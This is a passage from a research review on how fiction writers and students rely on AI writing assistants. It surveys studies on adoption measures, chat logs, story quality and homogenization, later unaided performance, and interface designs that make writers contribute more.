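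Researchers could first remove from the replies anything the writer had already mentioned, then measure how much of the rest appears in her story. They would still need a baseline from unaided writers who started from the same premise. Otherwise, the hobbyist's story would match the replies better than theirs simply because she and the assistant were both writing about a mechanic with a canary.

The comparison with unaided writing also works only if those writers used no AI. Welzel and Vincent recruited 54 people and excluded seven who appeared to have used outside AI tools. Anyone they missed would probably have made the unaided answers more like the AI text, causing the study to underestimate adoption.

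### The pace of new meaning in a draft

Umarova and colleagues tried to measure how quickly a draft gained new ideas, whatever their source, unlike the measures above, which all track the assistant's contribution. They asked 29 students to write two articles each, based on charts about climate change, gun violence or COVID-19. For one article, the students used an auto-complete system that suggested four next sentences. For the other, they used an assistant that asked four Socratic questions, which are open questions meant to make a writer examine assumptions and consider alternatives. The suggestions and questions appeared in a drop-down menu when the student pressed tab, so neither system was a chat interface.

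The program took snapshots of each draft, and the researchers calculated what they call semantic expansion between one snapshot and the next:

semantic expansion = 1 − similarity / (change in the number of sentences + 1)

Similarity is computed from embeddings, so a draft with unchanged meaning has a similarity of 1. If a student changes some words without adding a sentence and the similarity falls to 0.8, the expansion is 1 − 0.8/1 = 0.2.

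Umarova and colleagues divided similarity by the number of sentences to account for the amount of text, but this counts repetition as expansion. If a student pastes in three sentences that repeat what is already there and the similarity stays at 1, the expansion is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The repetition scores higher than a real change of direction in an existing sentence. Deleting three sentences would also count as expansion, because the formula ignores whether text was added or removed.

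Articles written with the Socratic assistant expanded more than those written with auto-complete, but the way a student worked made a much bigger difference. Drafts expanded most when the student and the AI built on each other's ideas, and almost as much when students wrote fairly independently. AI-led sessions, in which most of the new ideas came from the AI's suggestions, produced the fewest new ideas overall.

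This last result suggests that the AI's ideas did not make up for the ones students failed to contribute. But after the students had written their articles, the researchers sorted the sessions by who had produced the ideas. Students who knew or cared more about climate change would contribute more ideas and so fall outside the AI-led group. The comparison therefore can't show that letting the AI lead made anyone less inventive.

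Two students used even the Socratic assistant as a source of ready-made text. They requested many questions at once, sorted them by topic and edited them into prose, so they never had to answer the questions.

#### Echoing and early copyediting

Umarova and colleagues identified two patterns in the logs that coincided with a lack of new ideas. In "mindless echoing", a student keeps adding text that only repeats the AI's suggestions. The log contains a long run of insertions and deletions that produces a lot of text but little new meaning. In premature copyediting, the student spends a long time polishing a few early sentences while the article still needs ideas. The log contains many small changes that add little text or meaning. Some students wrote whole articles in this way without forming a clear opinion.

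It was a good sign when the student initiated a change of topic, which appears in the log as a small addition at the start of a sentence or paragraph that greatly changes the meaning. One student "baited the AI" by starting a new subject to get more useful suggestions.

These patterns could be useful in studies of fiction, but researchers have to set thresholds for how much text is a lot and how little expansion is too little. Umarova and colleagues say the thresholds depend on the topic, the length of the task and the purpose of the study. They are harder to set for fiction because normal work can look like a problem in the log. A novelist who spends a morning on her first paragraph may be finding the narrator's voice, and a ghost story may repeat an image on purpose.

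The researchers also built a version of auto-complete that withheld suggestions for two minutes whenever it detected echoing. They give the example of one student, who produced about as many new ideas with this version as with the ordinary one, in much less time. The student could have worked faster for many other reasons, such as practice or an easier topic, so this is an example of how researchers could use the logs rather than evidence that the pause works.

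### What logs of real story writing show

Experiments can record a whole document but have to give people a task, whereas public chat logs show people asking for the stories they want. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used logs from the public chatbot WildChat. They extracted 275,635 English prompts asking for a story (median prompt length 114 words) and looked for cases in which people had revised an earlier prompt and sent it again.

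They used Jaccard similarity for this, but compared prompts instead of stories, and three-word sequences instead of single words. They grouped prompts that scored at least 0.5, then linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one, which produced 24,291 branching trees of revisions. Half the trees contained three prompts or fewer, and the largest contained 1,811.

About 40% of the edits changed the plot, for example by adding an event or continuing the story, while about 14% changed a character's description and 3% changed specific lines of dialogue. So these users were making decisions about their stories, many of them in the prompt. A measure based only on the finished text would count plot events that the user had typed in as the assistant's. The percentages cover only edits to prompts, not follow-up requests such as "make it about a cat".

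Deshmukh and colleagues found that revising a prompt made the story's vocabulary only slightly more distinctive. They took 600 trees with at least three revisions in a row and compared the first story with the last, scoring how distinctive its vocabulary was among the stories of other users. However, a revision can succeed without making the vocabulary more distinctive, for example when the user wants a happier ending.

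The logs also show that a single conversation can mislead a researcher, because when users revised an earlier prompt, they did it in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. Anyone who treated each conversation as a separate session would see a person accept the first story, even if that person had spent the whole evening reworking the plot. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied writing sessions of all kinds in WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that users refined and explored the output instead of just accepting it. They may have underestimated how much refining people did, because they left out revisions made in new conversations. But people who refine the output can still rely heavily on the assistant, for example by asking for ten versions of a scene and taking every sentence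 from them.

#### Writers or readers

Some WildChat users repeatedly ask for the same story, or a very similar one, sometimes for months. Gupta and colleagues call them "infinite story demanders". Some may be dissatisfied writers who cannot get the story right, but Gupta and colleagues think that many enjoy reading endless variations, which would make them closer to readers than to writers. If a person types a premise and reads the result, any measure of adoption would show that the assistant wrote everything, but it makes little sense to call this over-reliance if she only wanted something to read.

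We can't tell from the logs which of these descriptions fits, because they end with the assistant's reply and don't record whether the user published the story, rewrote it or closed the window. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) also compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 Bing Copilot users and found that WildChat heavily overrepresents highly active, proficient users. WildChat is therefore good evidence of what enthusiasts do when they generate stories, but not of how often a typical hobbyist generates them.

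### When the traces and the writers disagree

In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, 37 of the 47 participants said they had used the AI text, 22 of them in the creative task and 15 in the analytical one. About half of the participants had the AI text for each task, so nearly everyone who received the scene outline reported using it, while many who received the complete analysis said they had not. The text measures show the reverse, with clear adoption in the analytical task and hardly any in the creative one.

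The gap in the creative task probably arose because people used the outline in ways the measures could not detect. Of the 37 participants who explained how they had used the AI text, 22 mentioned direction and only 10 mentioned wording. The gap in the analytical task is harder to explain. Some people may have been reluctant to admit that they had used a finished answer, and others may have absorbed a few phrases without noticing. Researchers could test the second explanation by checking whether answers from participants who denied using the text resembled it more than the unaided answers did. If so, those participants either had not noticed its influence or had not been honest about it.

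Participants were also asked whether they would have written something different without the AI, which cannot be measured from the text. They said yes in 28 of the 47 cases, and they mentioned different ideas more often than different wording. These answers are guesses, but they suggest that a study limited to wording would miss the influence that participants considered most important. One researcher sorted all the answers, and the study did not test whether a second person would have sorted them the same way, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

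Ownership ratings raise a similar problem. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, students who mainly asked for whole essays felt less ownership than those who never used ChatGPT. Students who mainly asked for ideas or feedback pasted almost nothing, and their ratings did not differ significantly from the non-users'. The ratings and the pasted text agree, but both could miss borrowed ideas, since a student who took an argument from ChatGPT and typed it out would paste nothing and still report high ownership. People are also bad at remembering which ideas came from an AI once they have put them into their own words. The comparison included only six non-users, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of ownership.

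A writer who can see her score may also change how she writes. Of the four students who tried Welzel and Vincent's similarity display, one was reassured that the structure score was lower than expected. Another kept trying to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". The simplest way to lower them is to reword the assistant's sentences, which leaves its ideas in place. The hobbyist could bring her score close to zero by rewriting the humming as a tune that drifts up from beneath the engine, and she might then feel surer that the mechanic was her own invention.

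Replaying the session with the writer, as Bhat and colleagues did, can settle some of these questions. Umarova and colleagues interviewed their students in the same way. One student had composed an entire article by sorting and repeating the AI's suggestions, and apparently noticed nothing wrong until reading it properly for the first time in the interview. The student laughed and said, "This doesn't make any sense!"

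## What leaning on the assistant costs the story and the writer

Traces in a text can show that a writer relied on an assistant, but this is over-reliance only if something is lost. For fiction, the three obvious candidates are a worse story, stories by different people that resemble one another, and weaker writing once the assistant is gone. To find out whether stories get worse, researchers have to assign the assistant at random and ask readers to judge the stories without knowing who had one. To measure similarity, they need many stories on the same subject. To test later skill, they have to take the assistant away and give everyone the same task, including a comparison group that never had help.

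### Better stories that are more alike

Much of this research starts from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. Of these, 95 worked without AI, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. About 88% of those who could request ideas did so. They could not paste the ideas into their stories.

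They also could not reply to it, because the button always sent the same request for a given topic. In an interview with Dolan (2024), published as *New study on AI-assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*, Doshi and Hauser explained that if participants had written their own prompts, better writers might have written better ones, making it hard to isolate the effect of the ideas. The experiment is therefore good evidence about receiving an idea, but weaker evidence about chatting with an assistant for an hour.

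Another 600 people rated six stories each on nine-point scales, before learning whether the writers had used AI. The novelty score was the average of ratings for how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its audience, could be developed into a book and might be published. The table shows how scores differed from those for stories by writers who had no AI.

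| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (1–9) | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
| Usefulness (1–9) | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but the gains in quality are modest and went mostly to writers who scored low on a quick creativity test. Before writing, everyone had listed ten words as different from one another as possible. Among people with low scores, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5% and ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6%. This put their stories level with those of the high scorers, who gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser estimated these figures from a line fitted across all the scores, and listing unrelated words is a different skill from telling a story, so "less creative writers" describes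 the low scorers only loosely.

The similarity score compares each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Without AI, the average score was about 90, and individual scores spanned 8.1 points. The increase of 0.87 points is about a tenth of that range, so the effect is real but small.

Readers could rate the stories as more novel even though the stories had become more alike, because each reader saw only two stories on each topic and couldn't know how many other writers had received a similar idea. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by asking the AI, but if everyone asks, fiction as a whole becomes less varied. Much of that loss falls on readers and on writers who want to stand out, while a hobbyist who shows a story to a few friends may lose nothing.

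### The same questions with newer models

Later studies mostly agree that AI help raises the average rating. Nguyen and colleagues used a 2025 version of Qwen3 and had people judge whether each three-to-five-sentence story was usable and how creative it was. Average quality generally rose with the share of writers using AI. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), in which some participants used Claude Opus 4.6, also found that AI improved the quality of essays on argumentative and creative prompts.

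These ratings mainly show what ordinary readers think of very short pieces, and some faults show only in longer ones. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Russell and colleagues, who found that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy, single-thread plots. Few readers would notice the lack of a subplot in a five-sentence story. The faults were found in stories written by models, so a writer who uses an assistant takes them on only to the extent that she leaves the plot and the explaining to it.

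Newer models still write stories that resemble one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic narrative that was close to individual human stories, but their stories as a group lacked the variety of the human ones. Telling a model what to avoid made no meaningful difference, and neither did changing its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are.

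Li and colleagues, who used the older GPT-4 Turbo, give the example of two separate chains with no human contributors in which the model wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. The versions differed only in how they set up the character's background. They also had another language model label what each contributor did to the story. Paraphrasing made up 44% of GPT-4 Turbo's operations. People dropped plot elements (14% of their operations) or transformed them (8%) more often than the model did, which may be why their stories ended up further apart.

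#### How many writers use the same assistant

The similarity among all the stories in circulation also depends on how many of the writers used AI. Nguyen and colleagues express this as a formula. If a share *x* of writers use the AI and someone picks two stories at random, the average difference between them is:

diversity = (1 − x)² × U + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Suppose two stories differ by 0.4 on average when both writers used an AI assistant, and by 0.6 when only one or neither did. If half of the writers use AI, diversity, measured as the average difference across all pairs of stories, is 0.55. If all of them do, it is 0.40. Diversity falls by 0.05 when the first half adopt the assistant and by 0.15 when the second half do, because the loss comes from pairs in which both writers used it.

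A few AI users can add variety if their stories are unlike everyone else's. With M at 0.65 and a quarter of writers using AI, diversity is about 0.61, slightly higher than with no AI. Nguyen and colleagues found several such peaks when their assistant drew on five models and a range of personas (characters the model is told to adopt). They calculated the effect of adoption by mixing stories from separate groups, not by observing a real population adopt the tool. They also used structured interfaces and say their findings may not apply to conversational ones.

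*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 97 writers and ideas from varied AI personas. Similarity fell by 0.49 points when writers got one AI idea and by 0.36 when they got five, though neither change was statistically significant. The study was small, but its standard errors imply a true change of between about −1.5 and +0.5 with one idea, which excludes the 0.87 increase in the original experiment. The varied personas could plausibly explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different writers.

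In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories evolved over many rounds in networks of people, AI or both. The AI-only network began with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety, while the mixed network gained it and finished with the most. People in the mixed network passed stories back and forth with an AI and with one another, but typical use of chat assistants is closer to thousands of strangers each asking the same assistant for a plot. The increase in similarity between stories therefore remains the best-supported of the three costs, and it is also the one an individual writer is least likely to notice.

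### Working alone afterwards

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total. In the first, 460 people thought of creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe, with two minutes for each object. For the first three objects, each person saw either seven ideas from GPT-4o, seven general strategies for finding ideas, or nothing. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did one more object without help.

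In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The AI gave some of them the answer and others a set of associated words to help them find it. Then they all worked alone on two more problems.

People who had received guidance did worse on their own than people who had never had help. Their uses for objects were less original (p = 0.009), and their accuracy on the word problems was 10.6 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had received ideas or answers did not do significantly worse than those who had never had help. Those who had seen the strategies also went on producing ideas that were more alike. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have tired people or given them too much to read. Participants saw only fixed text and could not talk to the model.

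The strongest evidence that AI assistance can harm later performance comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solution to each fraction problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 fraction problems or five reading questions, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more questions. Participants could skip any question, and the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

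| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | d | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

Every difference is significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the effect was less than half as large.

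How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI, and those who had ignored it solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people in the AI group chose how to use it, and those who ignored it may have been more determined.

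Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. A less worrying explanation for part of the effect is that some participants may have been annoyed or unwilling to try, because they had just lost a tool that did the work for them and their pay did not depend on their answers. In the second experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen. The test came immediately, and Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

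AI can also improve later performance when it teaches. In the mathematics part of their 2026 study, Kumar and colleagues had people attempt a problem and then discuss it in a five-minute chat with a tutor based on GPT-5.2, which gave hints instead of solutions. They then answered about 59% of similar problems correctly without help, compared with about 42% for people who had no lesson. Adding two simulated fellow students who made mistakes raised the figure to about 65%, though the gain was not significant. The comparison with no lesson favors the AI, because that group got no teaching of any kind. Only 315 of the 614 people recruited passed the checks for attention and authenticity.

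The earlier experiments on creative tasks don't support a general rule that guidance is good for people and answers are bad; they found nearly the reverse. One difference is that the tutor responded to what each person had tried, while the strategies in those experiments were the same regardless of what the person was thinking.

None of these experiments involved fiction. Fraction problems are a poor stand-in for it, because a person who asks for the answer skips the whole exercise, while a writer who takes her plot from an assistant but writes every sentence herself still practises writing sentences. If she loses any skill, it is presumably plotting. Researchers could test this by having two groups write a story a week for several months, one with an assistant and one without. Everyone would then write alone, and readers would rate the plots and the prose separately.

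### What the brain-scan study can show

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine, and 18 used no tools. Each person wrote three essays under the same condition. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students in the Boston area and had 20 minutes to answer questions such as whether we should always think before we speak.

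The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures tiny voltage changes at electrodes on the scalp. They then calculated connectivity, or how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing.

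Only the fourth session tested what happened after people stopped using ChatGPT. Eighteen participants returned and switched conditions. Former ChatGPT users, now writing without tools, showed weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta ranges of brain-wave frequency. The paper's subtitle uses the term "cognitive debt" for the long-term downside.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more cautious reading of the original study. By their calculation, the design needed about 159 participants. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for so many. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few such connections did not necessarily have weak brain activity. In the beta range, the ChatGPT group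 had more of these connections than the group without tools. The original paper also contradicts itself about who quoted their essays more accurately in the fourth session.

The neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out to Scientific American that participants in the fourth session wrote about a topic they had already covered, which may use the brain differently from writing about a new one. He also noted that connectivity rose in people who switched to ChatGPT after working without it, whereas one might expect it to fall if the tool simply made people think less.

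Even a much larger study with the same result would not show harm by itself. Kosmyna told the magazine that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can mean that a person is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues mention lower motivation and a change of strategy as possible causes of weaker connectivity. Someone who pastes in half an essay is composing less, so her brain activity should look different. To show harm, researchers would need evidence that her essay was worse or that she wrote worse later on.

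The difficulty with quoting comes closer, because it concerns what people could do rather than their brain activity. But it may only mean that people do not memorise sentences they did not compose, and remembering a sentence is different from understanding the argument. The search-engine group, which also had outside help, quoted about as well as the group without tools. On their *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate coming up with ideas from writing them down. The study therefore cannot show whether handing over the ideas or the writing accounts for the difference, which a novelist deciding what to delegate would want to know.

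### When leaning pays

The assistant most clearly helps people who struggle to come up with a good story. Doshi and Hauser's low scorers wrote noticeably better stories when they could ask it for ideas, so judged on quality alone, asking was the better choice. The experiment does not show that they became better writers, because they did not go on to write a second story without the assistant.

Many people also hope that an assistant will cure writer's block. Doshi and Hauser name this as one way AI might help, but their experiment did not test it, since they gave everyone a short task and did not measure whether anyone was stuck. Testing this properly would mean recruiting people who had stalled on their own stories, giving half of them an assistant and counting how many in each group finished. The findings on persistence are a reason to have them write a second story alone, to check whether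 the assistant gets people through one block but makes them quicker to give up at the next.

The evidence on handing over part of the work is better. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, when a person planned a story and the model wrote and revised it, readers rated the result about as creative as stories written entirely by the model. These stories were also more varied, and people enjoyed the planning. When people did the revising instead, creativity ratings fell. A writer who likes inventing plots and dislikes writing prose could hand over the prose with little loss on these measures, though she might still feel that the result was not in her voice.

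How much effort a writer saves depends on which part of the work she delegates. Nguyen and colleagues found that people spent less time when they edited the AI's draft than when they wrote alone. When they wrote the draft and the AI finished it, they saved hardly any time but got higher ratings for quality. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) reports that Hong and colleagues (2025) found larger gains in critical thinking among students whose course deliberately gave the more routine writing tasks to AI, leaving them more time for analysis and revision. This is a rare case in which delegating seems to have helped people learn, though the skill was not storytelling.

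In all these studies, the researchers or teachers decided what to hand over to the assistant. Writers who decide for themselves may not choose well. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the most creative writers asked for ideas as often as the others, although the ideas did little for their stories, and people who thought poorly of their own stories were no more likely to have asked. Writers with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than unaided writers rated theirs, even though readers preferred the stories by writers with access. A writer who judges only by her own impression could easily give up an assistant that was improving her stories, or keep one that was not.

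## Changing what the assistant does without changing the interface

A chat assistant does little to stop a writer from handing over the wrong parts of the work. It usually answers at once in finished prose, but the chat window doesn't require that. When the hobbyist types one line about a frightening night mechanic, the reply in the same window could be a question about what the mechanic is afraid of, or a request that she describe the woman first.

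Several research teams have kept the interface the same but changed how the assistant behaves or how much input it requires from the writer. If writers then do more of the work themselves, the interface cannot be the only cause of over-reliance. However, most of these studies measured how people felt about the result, and only a few recorded what they did.

### Making the writer say more first

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, kept the model the same and varied how long people's prompts had to be. Each of 32 participants produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns, such as "apple", "doctor" and "house". They wrote one story themselves and prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo for the other three, with a different required prompt length each time. They could submit only one prompt per story, so they could not ask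 for changes.

| | 3-word prompt | 50–100 words | 150–200 words | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 1.96 | 3.95 | 4.65 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.31 | 2.78 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Minutes spent writing | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Participant's rating of the story (1–7) | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.34 | 4.69 |

Ownership more than doubled although the page and the model stayed the same, and most of the gain came with the 50-word minimum. People mainly used the extra words for the story itself. Only 4 of the 64 longer prompts contained only instructions, and the rest included at least some of the plot. In 60 words, the hobbyist would have room for the canary and the bus that her mechanic won't repair, leaving less for the model to invent. Participants did not rate any kind of story significantly better than another, and no outside readers judged the stories.

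In a second experiment with 34 other people, the gain in ownership levelled off. Ownership scores were 4.69, 4.70 and 4.54 with minimum prompt lengths of 150, 175 and 200 words, compared with 6.19 for stories written without AI. The stories also stopped getting closer to the prompts. One participant complained that if you supply an entire story, the model is "just washing away your work".

The remaining gap is more likely to come from the model replacing people's sentences with its own than from a lack of effort. In the first experiment, writing a prompt of at least 150 words took nearly as long as writing the story and was not significantly less demanding. The plateau is hard to apply to longer fiction because Joshi and Vogel tested only one story length. If it depends on the ratio of prompt length to story length, a writer would need a prompt of at least 2,250 words to reach it for a 3,000-word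 chapter, which would save her little work.

A compulsory minimum prompt length would annoy most users, so Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tried making short prompts tedious to send. Their page resembled ChatGPT and used GPT-4.5. A prompt of 150 words could be sent normally. To send a shorter one, people had to hold down the button for up to a minute or, in another version, move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. A 15-word prompt took 54 seconds or about 203 movements.

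| Median of 29 participants | Ordinary page | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership (0–100) | 28 | 41 | 47.5 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Both obstacles significantly raised participants' sense of ownership, but many people put up with them instead of writing more. Of the 29 participants, 15 ran into the button delay and 11 into the slider without adding anything to their prompt. Ownership also correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50) than with prompt length (0.28). One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection" to the story after using the slider, "since I sort of had to work for it". Moving a slider contributes nothing to a story, so part of the increase may reflect effort rather than authorship. Practice may explain another part, because everyone used the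 ordinary page first. Joshi and Vogel chose this order so that the habit of writing long prompts would not carry over to it.

They then gave 30 new people the same obstacles plus short AI-generated questions, for example about how the characters' relationship influences the story. The median prompt grew to 155 words with the button and 150.5 with the slider, almost exactly the length at which the obstacle disappeared, so some people were probably writing to get past it. Ownership was not significantly higher than in the experiment without questions. However, median ownership for the button was 59 with questions and 41 without, and a real difference of that size could go undetected with about 30 people in each group.

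### Questions in place of sentences

The model in those experiments still replied with a finished story. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the kind of text the assistant offered. Participants outlined stories in an editor with a sidebar that showed unprompted suggestions. This was not a chat interface, but the page was the same in both conditions. In one 45-minute session, the sidebar offered next sentences that participants could click to add to the outline. In the other, it offered exploratory questions about the plot, which they could "like" but not insert.

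Of the study's 30 participants, 15 wrote and the other 15 played the part of the AI, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Those playing the AI watched the writer's screen and face, listened to her think aloud, and decided what to send and when. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted suggestions for them, and they mostly picked from its drafts without editing.

Writers reported significantly more autonomy and ownership with the questions, and they thought the AI had contributed less. They also felt their writing skills had improved more (p = 0.04), though nobody tested those skills. But they found the questions more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. One writer said following the AI's storyline and working out how to use it interrupted their train of thought. Another felt more in control with the ready-made sentences.

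In interviews, however, writers said the sentences mostly added description, while the questions more often gave the plot a direction. This means they felt freer with the kind of suggestion that supplied more of the story's events. If an assistant asks the hobbyist whether her mechanic might have died years ago and she builds the story on that, she has taken far more from the assistant than a detail like the grey braid. But because she typed every word herself, she may soon forget where the idea came from, and her stronger sense of ownership could hide how much she relied on the assistant.

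Yin and colleagues argue that writers can keep their autonomy when the AI inspires them instead of supplying text. To measure this, they calculated how much the words added every ten seconds differed from the text so far, added up these differences, and divided the sum by how closely the writing resembled the AI's suggestions. In sessions with a high ratio, writers tended to feel a strong sense of autonomy and also to think the AI had contributed a lot. However, a writer who ignored every suggestion and kept introducing new vocabulary would also get a high ratio, so we can't conclude from the ratio alone that the suggestions inspired the writer.

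Writers typed 1.2 times as fast as their session average after receiving a suggestion. But the people playing the AI decided when to help by looking for frowns and pauses. A writer who has just paused will usually start typing again, and the average includes the pauses, so some of this increase would probably have happened without a suggestion.

In *LLM Asks, You Write*, Chen, Rau and Ma (2025) used questions in a setting closer to chat. Sixteen students at a Chinese university wrote two short pieces, with up to ten minutes for each. They used two pages with similar layouts and the same model. On one page, the model responded to prompts as usual. On the other, it asked questions and offered ideas when necessary, the student wrote the draft, and the model polished it on request.

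| | Student prompts, model writes | Model asks, student writes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent writing | 39% | 57% | 0.022 |
| Share of time spent editing | 15% | 8% | 0.041 |
| Sense of agency | 5.24 | 5.79 | 0.011 |
| Ownership | 3.47 | 4.19 | 0.010 |
| Self-expression | 2.90 | 3.48 | 0.008 |

The differences in agency and ownership are large (d of about 0.9), although 16 people are too few for a precise estimate. The writing time is especially useful because it records what the students did. Two days later, they reread both pieces and rated the guided one as more authentic. They also thought they could reproduce it more easily (64 compared with 53). Nobody rated the quality of the writing, so the study cannot show whether the guided pieces were worse.

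Unlike the story writers, these students did not find the questions more demanding, possibly because they were asked to draw on their own lives. A person can answer a question about a real grandmother from memory, but has to make up more to answer one about a fictional mechanic. The story writers also received unsolicited suggestions, which could have added to the pressure.

### Who writes the first draft

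A much larger experiment on the assistant's role had people write a news article instead of a story. In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to one of two ways of working with GPT-4o mini. The page looked the same for both groups. With "automation", people entered a title, keywords and a length, and the model wrote a draft that they could edit. With "augmentation", they wrote the article first and could then use the model to improve it. If they sent only keywords, the assistant asked them to write a rough draft of about 100 words themselves.

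People who wrote first reported much more ownership, averaging 5.45 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.97 (d ≈ 1.0). They also identified more with the role of journalist, 5.14 compared with 4.37 (d ≈ 0.5). Ownership can therefore differ widely even when the interface stays the same. But the difference is partly due to the study's design, because one of the ownership items was "The article felt like a product of my own efforts", and only one group had to write an article.

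Half of each group wrote about a shortage of teachers and half about pineapple on pizza. Zwingmann and colleagues expected the assistant's role to matter more for the serious topic, but found no sign of this. However, people rated the serious task only half a point more meaningful, and the whole session typically took 11 minutes, so the experiment gives little idea of how someone would feel about a novel she had been planning for years.

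People who choose to do their own drafting also seem to keep their sense of authorship. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, those who used the model only for information or advice rated their essays much as people without a model did. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays, though they found less of their own voice in them. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of assigned roles because participants chose how to use the model.

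#### Ghostwriter or sounding board

The assistant's role can affect the quality of the work. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write advertising copy. Some worked without AI, some used a language model as a ghostwriter that produced drafts, and some used it as a sounding board that commented on what they had written. Chen and Chan measured the quality of the ads by how often people clicked on them on social media.

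Non-experts who used the sounding board wrote significantly better ads than non-experts without AI and caught up with the experts. Experts who used the ghostwriter wrote worse ads than experts without AI. According to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), a later paper that discusses the experiment, the model's drafts anchored the experts to generic solutions. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the most creative story writers did not do worse with AI, perhaps because a three-sentence idea is easier to ignore than a full draft.

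These results apply only partly to fiction. The feedback made the non-experts' ads more similar in meaning to the experts' ads, which is an improvement when the goal is to get clicks. Feedback that pushes a novelist towards what competent stories usually do might improve her chapter but remove what was unusual about it. If she asks the assistant only for criticism, she still writes her own sentences, but the criticism may change her taste.

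An assistant meant to act as a sounding board can also slip out of that role during a conversation. *Musical Mirrors* (2026), a songwriter's account of using a language model this way, warns that keeping it in the role takes active effort. Otherwise, the model's overconfident interpretation can crowd out what the artist was beginning to hear in the song. This is one person's experience, but the problem could easily arise with a story. A hobbyist might ask what is wrong with the opening of her story about a mechanic, and the assistant might reply that he is really grieving for someone. She might then write the next draft about grief instead of developing her own idea of the character.

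### Refusing the request

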